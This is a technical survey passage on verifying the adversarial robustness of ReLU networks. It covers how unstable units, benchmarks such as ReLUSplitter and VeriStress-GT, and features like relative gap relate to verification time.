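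$$f(x)_y - f(x)_c > \epsilon\|a_c\|_1 \quad \text{for every } c \neq y .$$

The vector $a_c$ is the gradient of the logit gap at $x$, so backpropagation can compute it. A ten-class network needs nine such gradients and no search. The gradient also gives the worst-case input, found by moving each pixel by ε against the sign of its entry in $a_c$. A one-step attack aimed at each rival class therefore finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, and if every attack fails, the image is provably robust.

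CROWN computes this bound exactly because there are no undecided ReLUs to replace with straight lines. Plain interval arithmetic may give a looser bound because it misses cancellation, even between stable units. If the quantity in Xiao and colleagues' cancellation example were the margin, the network would be robust and fully stable, but interval arithmetic would fail to prove it robust.

An artificial benchmark shows how little size matters in this case. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, present VeriStress-GT, a generator of verification problems whose robustness follows from a mathematical proof. One of its constructions passes each pixel $x_j$ through

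$$t + \max(\alpha - x_j, 0) + \max(x_j - \beta, 0),$$

where the interval from α to β contains every value the pixel can take. Both ReLUs are then stably inactive, the result is always $t$, and any network placed after it receives a constant input. With later networks up to 50 layers deep, four verifiers proved all five problems in an average of 3.6 to 5.6 seconds. The fifth did not support the network's structure.

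Trained image classifiers are rarely this simple. Even the most stable of Mao and colleagues' certified CIFAR-10 networks had more than 2,000 unstable units per image.

### Small counterexamples

A fully stable network is quick to verify but need not be robust. Take an image with two pixels, $x = (0.5, 0.5)$, and let each pixel change by at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Two hidden units have pre-activations $x_1 + 1$ and $x_2 + 1$, so both are stably active. The margin is the first unit's output minus the second's, plus 0.1, which simplifies to $x_1 - x_2 + 0.1$. At $x$ the margin is 0.1, but its coefficient vector $a = (1, -1)$ has $\|a\|_1 = 2$, so its minimum is $0.1 - 0.1 \cdot 2 = -0.1$, reached at the adversarial example $(0.4, 0.6)$.

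Robustness does not require stability either. Suppose that the margin at the same image is

$$1 + \max(x_1 - 0.5, 0) + \max(0.5 - x_1, 0).$$

Both units are unstable for any ε above zero, yet the margin never falls below 1. This is easy to prove because ReLU outputs can't be negative, and it would be just as easy with a thousand more units that only added to the margin.

A classifier can be useless even if all its ReLUs are stable. If all its weights are zero and the last layer's bias is largest for "7", it labels every image a 7. Its pre-activations don't depend on the input, so every ReLU is stable at any ε, and a verifier can prove the classifier robust on every image of a 7. Its provable accuracy on MNIST is about 10%, the same as its ordinary accuracy. Zero weights and large biases would also bring the RS loss close to its lowest possible value, which is one reason to use that loss only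 alongside a classification loss.

### The same function with more unstable units

Stability depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Let $\hat z$ be the pre-activation of a stably active unit, with range $[l, u]$, and choose any number τ strictly between $l$ and $u$. Then

$$\hat z = \tau + \max(\hat z - \tau, 0) - \max(\tau - \hat z, 0).$$

If $\hat z$ is above τ, the first ReLU outputs the difference and the second outputs zero. If it is below τ, the reverse holds. The right-hand side always equals $\hat z$, but both of its ReLUs are unstable, because $\hat z - \tau$ ranges from a negative value, $l - \tau$, to a positive one, $u - \tau$. Replacing one stable unit with two unstable ones in this way changes none of the network's outputs, so its accuracy and robustness stay the same.

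The replacement can make a proof harder. Suppose two hidden units have the same pre-activation $\hat z$, which ranges over [1, 3], and the margin is 0.3 plus the first output minus the second. The two outputs cancel, so the margin is always 0.3, and the formula for stable networks proves this directly. If the first unit is rewritten with τ = 2, the triangle relaxation lets the subtracted ReLU output 0.5 at $\hat z = 2$, where its true output is zero. The lower bound on the margin then falls to −0.2, and the verifier has to split that ReLU into two cases to recover 0.3.

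The effect depends on the rest of the network. If the margin were just $\hat z$, the relaxed lower bound would still be 1, because the relaxation is exact at the ends of the range. The added instability loosens the bound only where the proof relies on cancellation between this unit and others that depend on the same pixels.

### ReLUSplitter

Li and Nguyen's *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025) uses this identity in a tool called ReLUSplitter, which is designed to make verification problems harder without changing their correct answers. Retraining a network could also make it harder to verify, but might change whether it is robust.

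For a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the tool creates two units in the same layer,

$$n_a = \max\big(s_+(w \cdot x + b - \tau),\, 0\big), \qquad n_b = \max\big(s_-(w \cdot x + b - \tau),\, 0\big),$$

with $s_+ > 0$ and $s_- < 0$. A unit in a new layer then recombines them as $\max(n_a/s_+ + n_b/s_- + \tau,\, 0)$, which equals the original output. The tool's other units pass their outputs through the new layer unchanged. Splitting many units in one layer therefore adds only one layer in total.

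In Li and Nguyen's worked example, a unit's pre-activation ranges over [3, 7] and τ is 4.5. With scales of 1 and −1, the new units range over [−1.5, 2.5] and [−2.5, 1.5]. The network goes from two unstable units to four, and Li and Nguyen count an increase from $2^2$ to $2^4$ possible cases. However, the two new units are never on together, and both are off only when the pre-activation is exactly τ. The pair therefore only doubles the number of cases that matter, to at most eight.

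By default, the tool splits stably active units in fully connected layers. The many outputs of a convolutional filter share one bias, so the tool has to use the same τ for all of them, and it picks a value that lies inside as many of their ranges as possible. It chooses τ at random for fully connected units and the scales at random for both kinds of unit.

Li and Nguyen tested it on problems from past verification competitions. The problems used ACAS Xu networks (small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions), fully connected MNIST networks, the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks of Oval21, and a group of CIFAR-10 residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. They kept only problems that verifiers had solved within 60 seconds for ACAS Xu or 120 seconds for the others, modified the first ReLU layer, and tripled the time limit.

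To control for network size, the experiment includes another network for each problem with the same number of extra units, but with τ = 0 and two positive scales that add up to 1. Each stably active unit then becomes two stably active units whose outputs sum to the original unit's output. The table gives verification times as multiples of the original network's time.

| Problems | Verifier | Control, mean | Destabilised, mean | Destabilised, median |
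|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| MNIST | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| MNIST | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 |
| MNIST | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 |
| MNIST | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 |
| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
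| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 |
| Residual | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 |
| Residual | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 |

The means are much higher than most of the medians because a few problems became far slower. The largest slowdown was 186-fold, for α,β-CROWN on a residual network. Many of the original problems were so easy that start-up time dominated, so extra unstable units added little to their total solving time. Time limits also hide part of the slowdown. On the 41 MNIST problems, all solvable before destabilisation, Marabou timed out on 13 destabilised networks, α,β-CROWN on three, nnenum on one and NeuralSAT on none. When Li and Nguyen reran 55 timeouts from the two CIFAR-10 sets with a 20-minute limit, the verifiers solved only seven.

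### Instability or extra units?

In all twelve comparisons, the mean slowdown was larger for the destabilised networks than for the controls. In most of them, the control took about as long as the original, so the extra units alone explain little of the slowdown. Selecting problems that were easy in their original form makes any modified version look slower, but this affected the controls in the same way.

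The clear exception is α,β-CROWN on the residual networks, where it timed out on some controls even though it quickly solved both the original and the destabilised versions. Something other than instability, perhaps the changed structure, must have affected those runs. The median difference between the destabilised networks and their controls was zero in this case, so the comparison is weak evidence for either explanation.

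The control also has two smaller flaws. First, its scales differ from those of the destabilised networks, and Li and Nguyen note that scaling can loosen some kinds of bounds. This probably matters little for interval arithmetic or the triangle relaxation, where multiplying a unit's input by a positive number and later dividing its output by the same number doesn't change the bounds. Second, the tool modified whole filters in the convolutional networks, so wherever a filter's original output was already unstable, the control has two unstable copies of it. This would make the controls harder to verify, so the experiment may understate the effect of instability.

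A bigger limitation is that the experiment does not separate the number of unstable units from how much they loosen the bounds. The largest gap between each new ReLU and its triangle, before scaling, is

$$\frac{(\tau - l)(u - \tau)}{u - l} .$$

In the worked example, the gap is 0.94 for τ = 4.5 but would be only 0.01 for τ = 3.01, even though both choices add the same number of unstable units. If τ is uniformly random, the average gap is a sixth of the range's width, so most of the new units loosen the relaxation considerably. Networks with τ close to one end of each range could be used to test whether the number of unstable units alone matters. Li and Nguyen's tool could generate such networks, but they did not run this comparison.

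The result is still the closest thing to a controlled experiment on stability, because ReLUSplitter adds unstable units without changing the function the network computes. Training methods that change the number of unstable units also change the weights, accuracy and robustness. The result shows that adding a particular kind of instability can make the same function much harder to verify. Removing a trained network's unstable units would not necessarily give an equal speedup, because those units are usually not redundant. A verifier could undo ReLUSplitter's changes by looking for pairs of units with proportional weights, but this would not remove a trained network's instability.

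### The competition benchmark

Li and Nguyen also submitted a ReLUSplitter benchmark to the 2025 verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for five verifiers on about 220 problems.

| Verifier | Proved | Counterexample found | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 151 | 20 | 77.7% |
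| PyRAT | 61 | 16 | 35.0% |
| nnenum | 22 | 2 | 10.9% |
| CORA | 6 | 0 | 2.7% |
| NNV | 0 | 4 | 1.8% |

These figures vary widely, but they do not measure the effect of destabilising a network, because the benchmark mixes original networks with destabilised ones, allows three times as long for the destabilised ones, and does not control for size. NeuralSAT, which Nguyen helps develop and which had performed best on the destabilised MNIST networks, did not take part in this benchmark. The 2026 competition included a new version of the benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN and a verifier called ACT among its entrants.

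### Unstable networks that are easy to verify

VeriStress-GT, by contrast, provides convolutional networks designed to have many unstable units that verifiers still handle well. Each layer shrinks perturbations, so if two inputs to a layer differ by at most $r$ in every coordinate, its outputs differ by at most $\lambda r$, where $\lambda < 1$. After $D$ layers, a perturbation of $\epsilon$ has shrunk to at most $\lambda^D\epsilon$.

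Let $\Phi(x')$ be the output of the last of these layers. Troxell and colleagues set every rival logit to zero and the true class's logit to

$$f(x')_y = \Gamma + w \cdot \big(\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\big).$$

The classifier's margin is Γ at the original image and can fall by at most $\|w\|_1\lambda^D\epsilon$, so the network is robust there if Γ is larger than this bound. For example, with λ = 0.9, ten layers, ε = 0.02 and $\|w\|_1 = 1$, the margin can fall by at most about 0.007.

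The generator makes units unstable by adjusting their biases. A unit whose pre-activation at $x$ is zero can switch under an arbitrarily small perturbation, so shrinking the perturbation does not make it stable. Troxell and colleagues built 50 such networks with 2 to 10 layers, setting the generator to make between 10% and 70% of units unstable, though the actual shares may differ. All five verifiers proved all 50 networks robust.

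The proofs are possible because each unstable unit has a very narrow range, and plain interval arithmetic is enough to complete them. If a layer shrinks every perturbation by a factor of λ, the absolute values of each unit's weights must sum to at most λ, and interval arithmetic uses exactly these sums. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, whether or not it is stable. The computed bounds therefore shrink at the same rate as the perturbation, and the verifier never has to split a unit.

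The number of unstable units is thus almost irrelevant to whether a proof exists without splitting. It may still have affected running times, which averaged 2.0 seconds for nnenum, 4.1 for PyRAT, 8.3 for Marabou, 61.0 for α,β-CROWN and 232.4 for NeuralSAT. The tests ran on CPUs without a graphics card, which probably slowed the last two.

### Pairs that are never both off

Another VeriStress-GT construction is much harder for some verifiers. Its units come in pairs with pre-activations

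$$\gamma + t_p \quad \text{and} \quad \gamma - t_p , \qquad t_p = w_p \cdot (x' - x),$$

where γ is positive. These always add up to 2γ, so at least one of them is positive. The network takes the larger of the two outputs, $r_p = \gamma + |t_p|$, and sets the true class's logit to the smallest $r_p$ over all the pairs. Every rival logit is zero. The margin is therefore at least γ for every input, although both units in a pair are unstable whenever $\gamma < \epsilon\|w_p\|_1$.

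A verifier that bounds the two units separately may allow both to be off at once, which cannot happen. For example, with γ = 0.1 and $t_p$ between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives $r_p$ a lower bound of zero instead of 0.1, which is not enough for a proof. Troxell and colleagues give this as the reason the construction is difficult.

For linear programs, though, a single pair is not hard. They find the exact minimum of 0.1, because the proof needs only lower bounds on the two outputs, and there the triangle is exact. The difficulty begins with the minimum over pairs, which a ReLU network has to compute with a subtraction:

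$$\min(r_1, r_2) = r_1 - \max(r_1 - r_2, 0).$$

If $t_1$ and $t_2$ vary independently between −1 and 1, then $r_1 - r_2$ ranges over [−1, 1]. The relaxation allows the subtracted ReLU to output 0.5 when $r_1 = r_2 = 0.1$, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.4. The benchmark networks have between 2 and 128 pairs, and the errors can build up as a network takes more minimums.

The next table compares this construction with the other ReLU networks in VeriStress-GT. Every problem is robust, the time limit was 600 seconds, and a dash means the verifier did not support the network's structure.

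| Construction | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant input to later layers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Shrinking perturbations | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pairs never both off | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Pairs with a shared filter | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Convex rival logits | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| ε close to the exact limit | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |

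On the pairs that are never both off, PyRAT proved all 14 problems in an average of 21 seconds, while Marabou proved two. Ease of proof therefore depends on the complete verifier used as well as on the network. The sample is small, and some of its problems may contain no unstable pairs, because Troxell and colleagues varied γ from 0.00001 to 100 and a large enough γ makes both units stably active.

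The pairs with a shared filter resemble those that ReLUSplitter creates. Both units in a pair receive the same filter response $s$ but have different biases, $b > c$, and the network adds $\max(s + b, 0) - \max(s + c, 0)$ to the true class's logit. This difference can't be negative because $b > c$. A relaxation that treats the units separately can allow negative values, and the error grows when many such pairs contribute to the margin.

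The networks in the last row of the table are difficult to verify because they are close to failing. Troxell and colleagues used a mixed-integer program to find the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for networks with hidden layers of 5 to 100 units. They set ε to a fraction of that distance, from 0.5 to more than 0.999. At 0.999, several verifiers wrongly reported an adversarial example because of their numerical tolerances.

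The networks with convex rival logits are the most direct example of why a count of unstable units can be misleading. The true class's logit is constant, and each rival's logit is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights minus a constant. This sum is convex, so its maximum is at a corner of the perturbation set. Troxell and colleagues computed that maximum and chose the constant to leave a positive margin. Their generator can set each ReLU's pre-activation to exactly zero at the original image, which makes the unit unstable at every ε. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by a million leaves it just as unstable but makes the gap in its triangle relaxation a million times as large. In their tests, verifiers slowed down or timed out as the bounds on these networks became looser.

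## How well the number of unstable units predicts verification effort

Networks built for a benchmark can have many unstable units and still be easy to verify. In trained networks, the number of unstable units may be a better guide to verification time. Tjeng and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both concluded that the two are closely related. Neither paper gives a correlation coefficient, but several can be calculated from their tables. The tables give the number of undecided units, meaning those that the verifier could not prove stable.

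### The case for the count

A verifier does not have to consider both states of every ReLU, so a larger network can take less time to verify than a smaller one. The largest of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 has 48,064 ReLUs, of which 312 were undecided on average, and verification took 46 seconds per image. An adversarially trained network with a tenth as many ReLUs had 546 undecided units and took 136 seconds.

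Xiao and colleagues changed the count more directly. They trained six MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 that differed only in the weight on the RS loss, and raising the weight reduced both the count and the average solving time. At the weight used in their main experiments, the network had 36% as many undecided units as the control, and solving was 13 times faster. At a higher weight, it had 16% as many, and solving was 65 times faster. In both cases, solving time fell roughly in proportion to the count raised to a power between 2.3 and 2.5. Solving time therefore fell faster than the count, but far more slowly than the worst-case limit of $2^U$ linear programs, which shrinks by a factor of about $2^{177}$ between the control and the main RS loss network.

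The relationship also appears with a current verifier, α,β-CROWN. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ranking the six networks by their share of unstable units gives the same order as ranking them by the verifier's average time. However, four of the six averaged between 177 and 184 seconds, against a time limit of 180 seconds, so much of that order depends on small differences.

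### Comparing eleven networks

Tjeng and colleagues list averages for eleven networks, five in their main comparison and six trained for larger radii or on CIFAR-10. The table gives rank correlations calculated from those averages. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. A node is one linear program in the solver's search.

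| Measure | Correlation with mean time | Correlation with mean nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided units | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Undecided units as a share of all units | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Total units | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| Classes eliminated by the bounds | −0.15 | −0.48 |

The number of unstable units predicts verification time much better than the total number of units does, as Tjeng and colleagues said, but it predicts the length of the search less well than it predicts total time. This is because their times include computing the bounds, which often takes longer than the search. For the small certified network at ε = 0.1, computing the bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds. The verifier solves linear programs only for units that interval arithmetic leaves undecided, so a network with many such units takes a long time to prepare even if the search is trivial. Part of the correlation with time therefore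 comes from computing the bounds rather than from splitting cases during the search.

A residual network trained on CIFAR-10 had 1,906 undecided units, by far the most of the eleven networks, but its searches averaged only 41 nodes. Those units were less than 2% of its total. The share of undecided units correlates with search length better than the count does, but it is almost unrelated to verification time, probably because the largest networks in this sample were slow to prepare and also had the smallest shares.

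Two MNIST networks with nearly equal numbers of undecided units required very different verification effort. A fully connected network with 500 ReLUs had 297.66 undecided units and needed an average of 4,641 nodes per image, while the network with 48,064 ReLUs had 311.96 undecided units and needed 8 nodes. One difference between the networks is in their logit bounds. A verifier can eliminate a class if the upper bound on its logit is below the lower bound on another class's logit. The bounds eliminated an average of 6.87 of the ten classes for the larger network and none for the smaller one, whose certified training had used a different kind of relaxation.

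In the main comparison of five networks, the number of eliminated classes looked like a strong predictor. Its correlation was −0.7 with time and −0.9 with nodes, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 for the number of unstable units. Adding the other six networks weakened the relationship considerably. For example, the small network trained for ε = 0.4 had only 2.67 classes eliminated per image but took 5.07 seconds to verify.

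These coefficients are all imprecise. With eleven networks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.62 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation between the count and time does. Six of the networks also share the same small architecture, so the eleven are not independent cases.

Verification effort also depends on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues verified the small certified network at ε = 0.1 with three mixed-integer solvers. The average time was 3.52 seconds with Gurobi, 18.92 with Cbc and 35.78 with GLPK, which timed out on almost 4% of images. The network and images were the same each time, so a count of unstable units can at best predict effort for a particular solver. These results are therefore limited evidence about current tools such as α,β-CROWN, which uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks, according to the 2026 competition report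 by Ladner and colleagues.

### Changing the radius, the dataset or the weights

Xiao and colleagues verified 22 networks with a limit of 120 seconds per image, and timed solving separately from building the program. Across the 22 networks, the rank correlation between the number of unstable units and the average solving time is 0.64. It falls to 0.39 when building time is included, mainly because the large networks had few unstable units but their programs took minutes to build.

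The number of unstable units predicts verification effort most reliably when networks differ in little else. In 20 of the 22 pairs of networks with the same dataset, perturbation radius and architecture, the network with fewer unstable units was faster to verify. The networks in each pair differ only in how Xiao and colleagues trained or pruned them, which is close to the choice between training methods that a practitioner faces.

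The number of unstable units is a much less reliable predictor of verification effort across radii. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3, the MNIST control networks had fewer unstable units (278.2, 198.3 and 160.9), but solving took longer (6.43, 9.41 and 11.80 seconds). For the RS loss networks, the count stayed between 101 and 109 while solving time rose from 0.49 to 2.78 seconds. A larger radius widens the ranges of the units that remain unstable, so each can loosen the bounds more, and it also leaves a smaller margin to prove.

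Two of these networks have the same small architecture and about 160 unstable units each. One was trained for ε = 0.1 with the RS loss and plain interval arithmetic, and solving took 0.96 seconds. For the other, the control for ε = 0.3, solving took 11.80 seconds.

Changing the dataset can have an even larger effect. The RS loss network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had only 54.2 undecided units, the fewest of all 22 networks, but took 22.33 seconds to solve, about as long as an MNIST network with 505.3 undecided units (21.99 seconds). Timeouts account for only about 3 of the 22.33 seconds, so the CIFAR-10 network was slow even on images where the solver finished. Each linear program may have taken longer because a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many input values as an MNIST image and the network's weights may have been less sparse. Leaving out this network raises the overall correlation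 from 0.64 to 0.80.

Weight pruning is the clearest case of solving time changing while the number of unstable units barely changed. When Xiao and colleagues pruned very small weights from an MNIST network, solving time fell from 21.99 to 11.71 seconds. Nearly all of the reduction came from fewer timeouts, which fell from 13.8% to 5.8% of images. Building the program also became about four times as fast.

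### Comparing images on one network

A network's average number of unstable units cannot explain why some images are far harder to verify than others. Tjeng and colleagues' adversarially trained fully connected network had an average of 55 unstable units. Half the images needed no search, and 95% needed at most three search nodes. The hardest image needed 103,481, about 12% of all the nodes explored for the 10,000 test images.

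Node counts are even more skewed for the large certified network. At least 99% of its images needed no more than one node, so the hardest 1% account for at least about 88% of the average of 8.18 nodes, and a single image accounts for a quarter. Correlations between network averages therefore depend heavily on a few difficult images.

Both papers report the number of undecided units only as an average over images, so their data do not show whether harder images have more of them. Xiao and colleagues describe the number of binary variables as strongly correlated with solving time, but add that "some solves would still take a long time despite having few binary variables". They call for more work on what else makes a program hard to solve.

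Such exceptions are likely, in part because images differ in their margins. If the true margin is large, a loose bound may be enough to prove robustness, so the verifier is most likely to need a long search on images that are robust by only a small amount.

The initial number of unstable units also does not determine how many the search must split, because some become stable during the search. Duong and colleagues found that the number of units their verifier stabilised this way was low on average but had high variance. Two images that start with the same number of unstable units could therefore need very different numbers of splits.

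### Training that targets the count

A measure that predicts verification effort across existing networks may become less useful once networks are trained to reduce that measure. The next table compares the RS loss's reductions in unstable units and in solving time for each of Xiao and colleagues' settings. Each figure is the control network's value divided by the value for the network trained with RS loss.

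| Setting | Reduction in undecided units | Reduction in solving time |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.8× | 13.1× |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 1.8× | 8.3× |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.6× | 4.2× |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.5× | 1.6× |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.3× | 3.7× |

The number of unstable units and the verification time both fell in every setting, so the RS loss worked as intended. On MNIST, larger reductions in the number of unstable units went with larger speedups. But the largest reduction, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, gave a smaller speedup than any MNIST setting, and a far smaller one than a curve fitted to the MNIST results would have predicted.

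The RS loss can also make solving faster without reducing the count. When Xiao and colleagues used plain interval arithmetic in training, the RS loss raised the number of undecided units in the MNIST network for ε = 0.3 from 160.9 to 179.0, but solving time fell from 11.80 to 6.43 seconds. At ε = 0.2, the count rose from 198.3 to 217.2 and solving time fell from 9.41 to 8.50 seconds. These are the two exceptions among the 22 matched pairs. The loss may have narrowed the ranges of units that stayed undecided, which would tighten the bounds. The networks were also less robust than the controls, so on some images the solver may have finished sooner by finding an adversarial example.

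The number of unstable units may exaggerate progress in training with the RS loss, because the loss pushes hardest on the units that loosen a relaxation least. Stabilising these units lowers the count by more than it tightens the bounds. The MNIST speedups suggest that this is not always a serious problem, perhaps because the ℓ1 penalty also narrowed the other units' ranges.

Liu and colleagues, and Han and Kim, found that later methods have sometimes produced networks with fewer unstable units but lower provable accuracy, so a low count alone is not a good reason to choose a training method.

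### The Difficulty Profile

Troxell and colleagues proposed the Difficulty Profile, a set of five measures that describe what makes a verification problem hard, one of which is the unstable fraction. None of the five requires access to a particular verifier's internal calculations.

| Measure | How it is computed |
|---|---|
| Minimum margin | The lowest margin found at sampled points in the perturbation set |
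| Relative gap | How far the interval lower bound on the margin is below that sampled minimum, divided by the size of the minimum |
| Unstable fraction | The share of ReLUs whose interval bounds straddle zero |
| Local-region complexity | The logarithm of the number of distinct margin gradients at the sampled points, after scaling and rounding |
| Gradient dimension | The number of input coordinates that the margin effectively depends on |

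The relative gap is $(M - L)/|M|$, where $M$ is the sampled minimum margin and $L$ is the interval lower bound, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $M$ is positive, the gap is below 1 exactly when $L$ is positive, in which case interval arithmetic already proves the image robust. For example, if $M = 0.1$ and $L = -0.4$, the gap is 5. A small margin and loose bounds both increase the gap, so it combines two sources of difficulty.

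The gradient dimension averages

$$\frac{\|g\|_1^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

over the sampled points, where $g$ is the gradient of the margin. It is 1 if the margin depends on a single pixel and $r$ if it depends equally on $r$ pixels. For a locally linear margin, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, which equals $\epsilon\|g\|_2$ times the square root of this ratio. An attacker can therefore do more damage when the same total sensitivity is spread over more pixels. Troxell and colleagues also expect a search to take longer in that case, since splitting on a few inputs will not isolate the problem.

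The timeouts of five verifiers were compared with the profiles of 225 VeriStress-GT problems and 120 problems from two older competition benchmarks. Each profile included the gradient dimension and the fraction of units that were unstable. This fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the gradient dimension was small. Instability seems to matter mainly when the margin is sensitive to many inputs.

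This finding may depend on the sample, which includes the 50 VeriStress-GT networks that shrink every perturbation and are easy to prove robust despite their unstable units. If their gradients are small enough to give a low gradient dimension, these networks alone could produce most of the pattern. Proofs can also be hard when the gradient dimension is low. Verifiers slowed down or timed out on the networks with convex rival logits as the relative gap grew, even though these networks have a gradient dimension near zero and a local-region complexity of zero.

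The competition benchmarks are closer to ordinary practice because their networks are trained. In a set of 90 problems with fully connected MNIST networks, the last 16 had relative gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest. Troxell and colleagues suggest that these extremely loose bounds were the main obstacle. For Oval21, a set of 30 problems with convolutional networks, they point to gradient dimension. Seven consecutive problems had gradient dimensions above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in the MNIST set, and no more than two verifiers could prove any of them. Both explanations are plausible, but Troxell and colleagues arrived at them after the verifiers had failed, by looking at which measure was extreme.

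No single ranking of problems by difficulty applies to every verifier. PyRAT solved the most MNIST problems, 47 of 90, but only 8 of the 30 Oval21 problems. Marabou solved 38 MNIST problems and the most Oval21 problems, 20.

Troxell and colleagues tried many other measures before choosing these five, and usually dropped those that correlated little with running time or timeouts. They replaced the raw number of unstable units with the fraction to adjust for network size. They also dropped the numbers of layers and parameters, because a large network can be easier to verify than a small one. They do not claim that the five measures capture everything that predicts running time.

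### Testing margin and sparsity separately

A correlation across trained networks cannot separate the effect of the margin on verification effort from that of instability, because both change with training and with the radius. Some networks in VeriStress-GT make the two effects easier to separate. They apply a power function instead of a ReLU, so they have no unstable ReLUs. Their margin is a polynomial, and the generator can set the gap δ between the perturbation set and a known point on the decision boundary.

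α,β-CROWN proved all five test problems within its 300-second limit with δ = 0.005, four with δ = 0.001 and one with δ = 0.0001. As the gap δ shrank, the radius ε also grew slightly, from 0.015 to 0.0199, so the smaller gap may not be the only cause of the drop. Raising the degree of the polynomial above 16 also led to timeouts. Changing the number of inputs from 50 to 300 or the number of hidden units from 50 to 500 made little difference. Five problems per setting is a small sample, but the results suggest that closeness to the boundary can make a proof hard without any ReLU instability.

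The margin is hard to use as a predictor in practice, mainly because finding its true minimum is the verification problem itself. Sampling or an attack gives only an upper bound on that minimum.

Weight sparsity is easier to measure, and experimental evidence suggests that it helps. Xiao and colleagues' pruning result is one example. In another, Tjeng and colleagues took the fully connected network that had needed 4,641 nodes per image and set 90% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero. The average verification time fell from 312.4 to 22.2 seconds, and timeouts fell from 16.45% to 0.79% of images. The error rate on unaltered images rose from 4.18% to 4.93%.

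They also rescaled the remaining weights to keep each layer's ℓ1 norm the same. Apart from the effect of limits on pixel values, this leaves the average width of the hidden units' ranges unchanged, so the speedup did not come from narrower ranges. The positions of those ranges did change, which could have made more units stable, but Tjeng and colleagues do not report how many were stable after pruning. They suggest that sparsity helps by making the program smaller and by removing tiny coefficients that cause numerical problems. Both reasons apply to mixed-integer solvers, but sparsity may help less with verifiers that compute bounds by multiplying whole weight matrices on a graphics processor.

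The relative gap is probably the best simple alternative to the count, because it measures how much tighter the bounds must become before a proof succeeds. However, it is computed with interval arithmetic, and most current verifiers start with tighter bounds. A problem with a huge interval gap can therefore be easy if those bounds account for the cancellation that interval arithmetic misses. A gap computed with CROWN would probably predict verification effort better for α,β-CROWN, but it would take more computation.

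### Predicting running time from several features

Since at least 2004, researchers in logical satisfiability have combined numerical features of a problem to predict how long a solver will take. *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions* (2017) describes this history and presents a method for predicting a whole distribution of running times instead of only the average, which suits solvers whose running time varies widely. The paper also describes a 2005 method that predicted the time remaining from features of both the problem and the solver's current state, then used the predictions to divide time among several algorithms.

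Past running times can also help predict verification time. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) considers changes to a meaningful feature of an image instead of independent changes to each pixel. Its method divides the allowed changes into a sequence of smaller sets and tries to choose sizes that minimize the total verification time. It predicts the time for the next set from the times for earlier ones. Because the network and image stay the same, the prediction does not have to account for the differences in dataset and architecture that make the number of unstable units an unreliable predictor.

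Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, train models to predict timeouts directly from features of each branch-and-bound problem, and stop runs early if they are predicted to time out. This reduced total running time by an average of 64% while proving a comparable number of images robust.

A model can save most of the verification time without predicting running times accurately. Suppose 70 of 100 images take 20 seconds each and the other 30 reach a limit of 600 seconds. The timeouts use 18,000 of the 19,400 seconds. A model that identified all 30 after one minute would reduce the total to 3,200 seconds, a saving of 84%, even if it could not distinguish a 10-second proof from a 50-second one. If the model stops a run that would have produced a proof, that proof is lost and the image counts as undecided.
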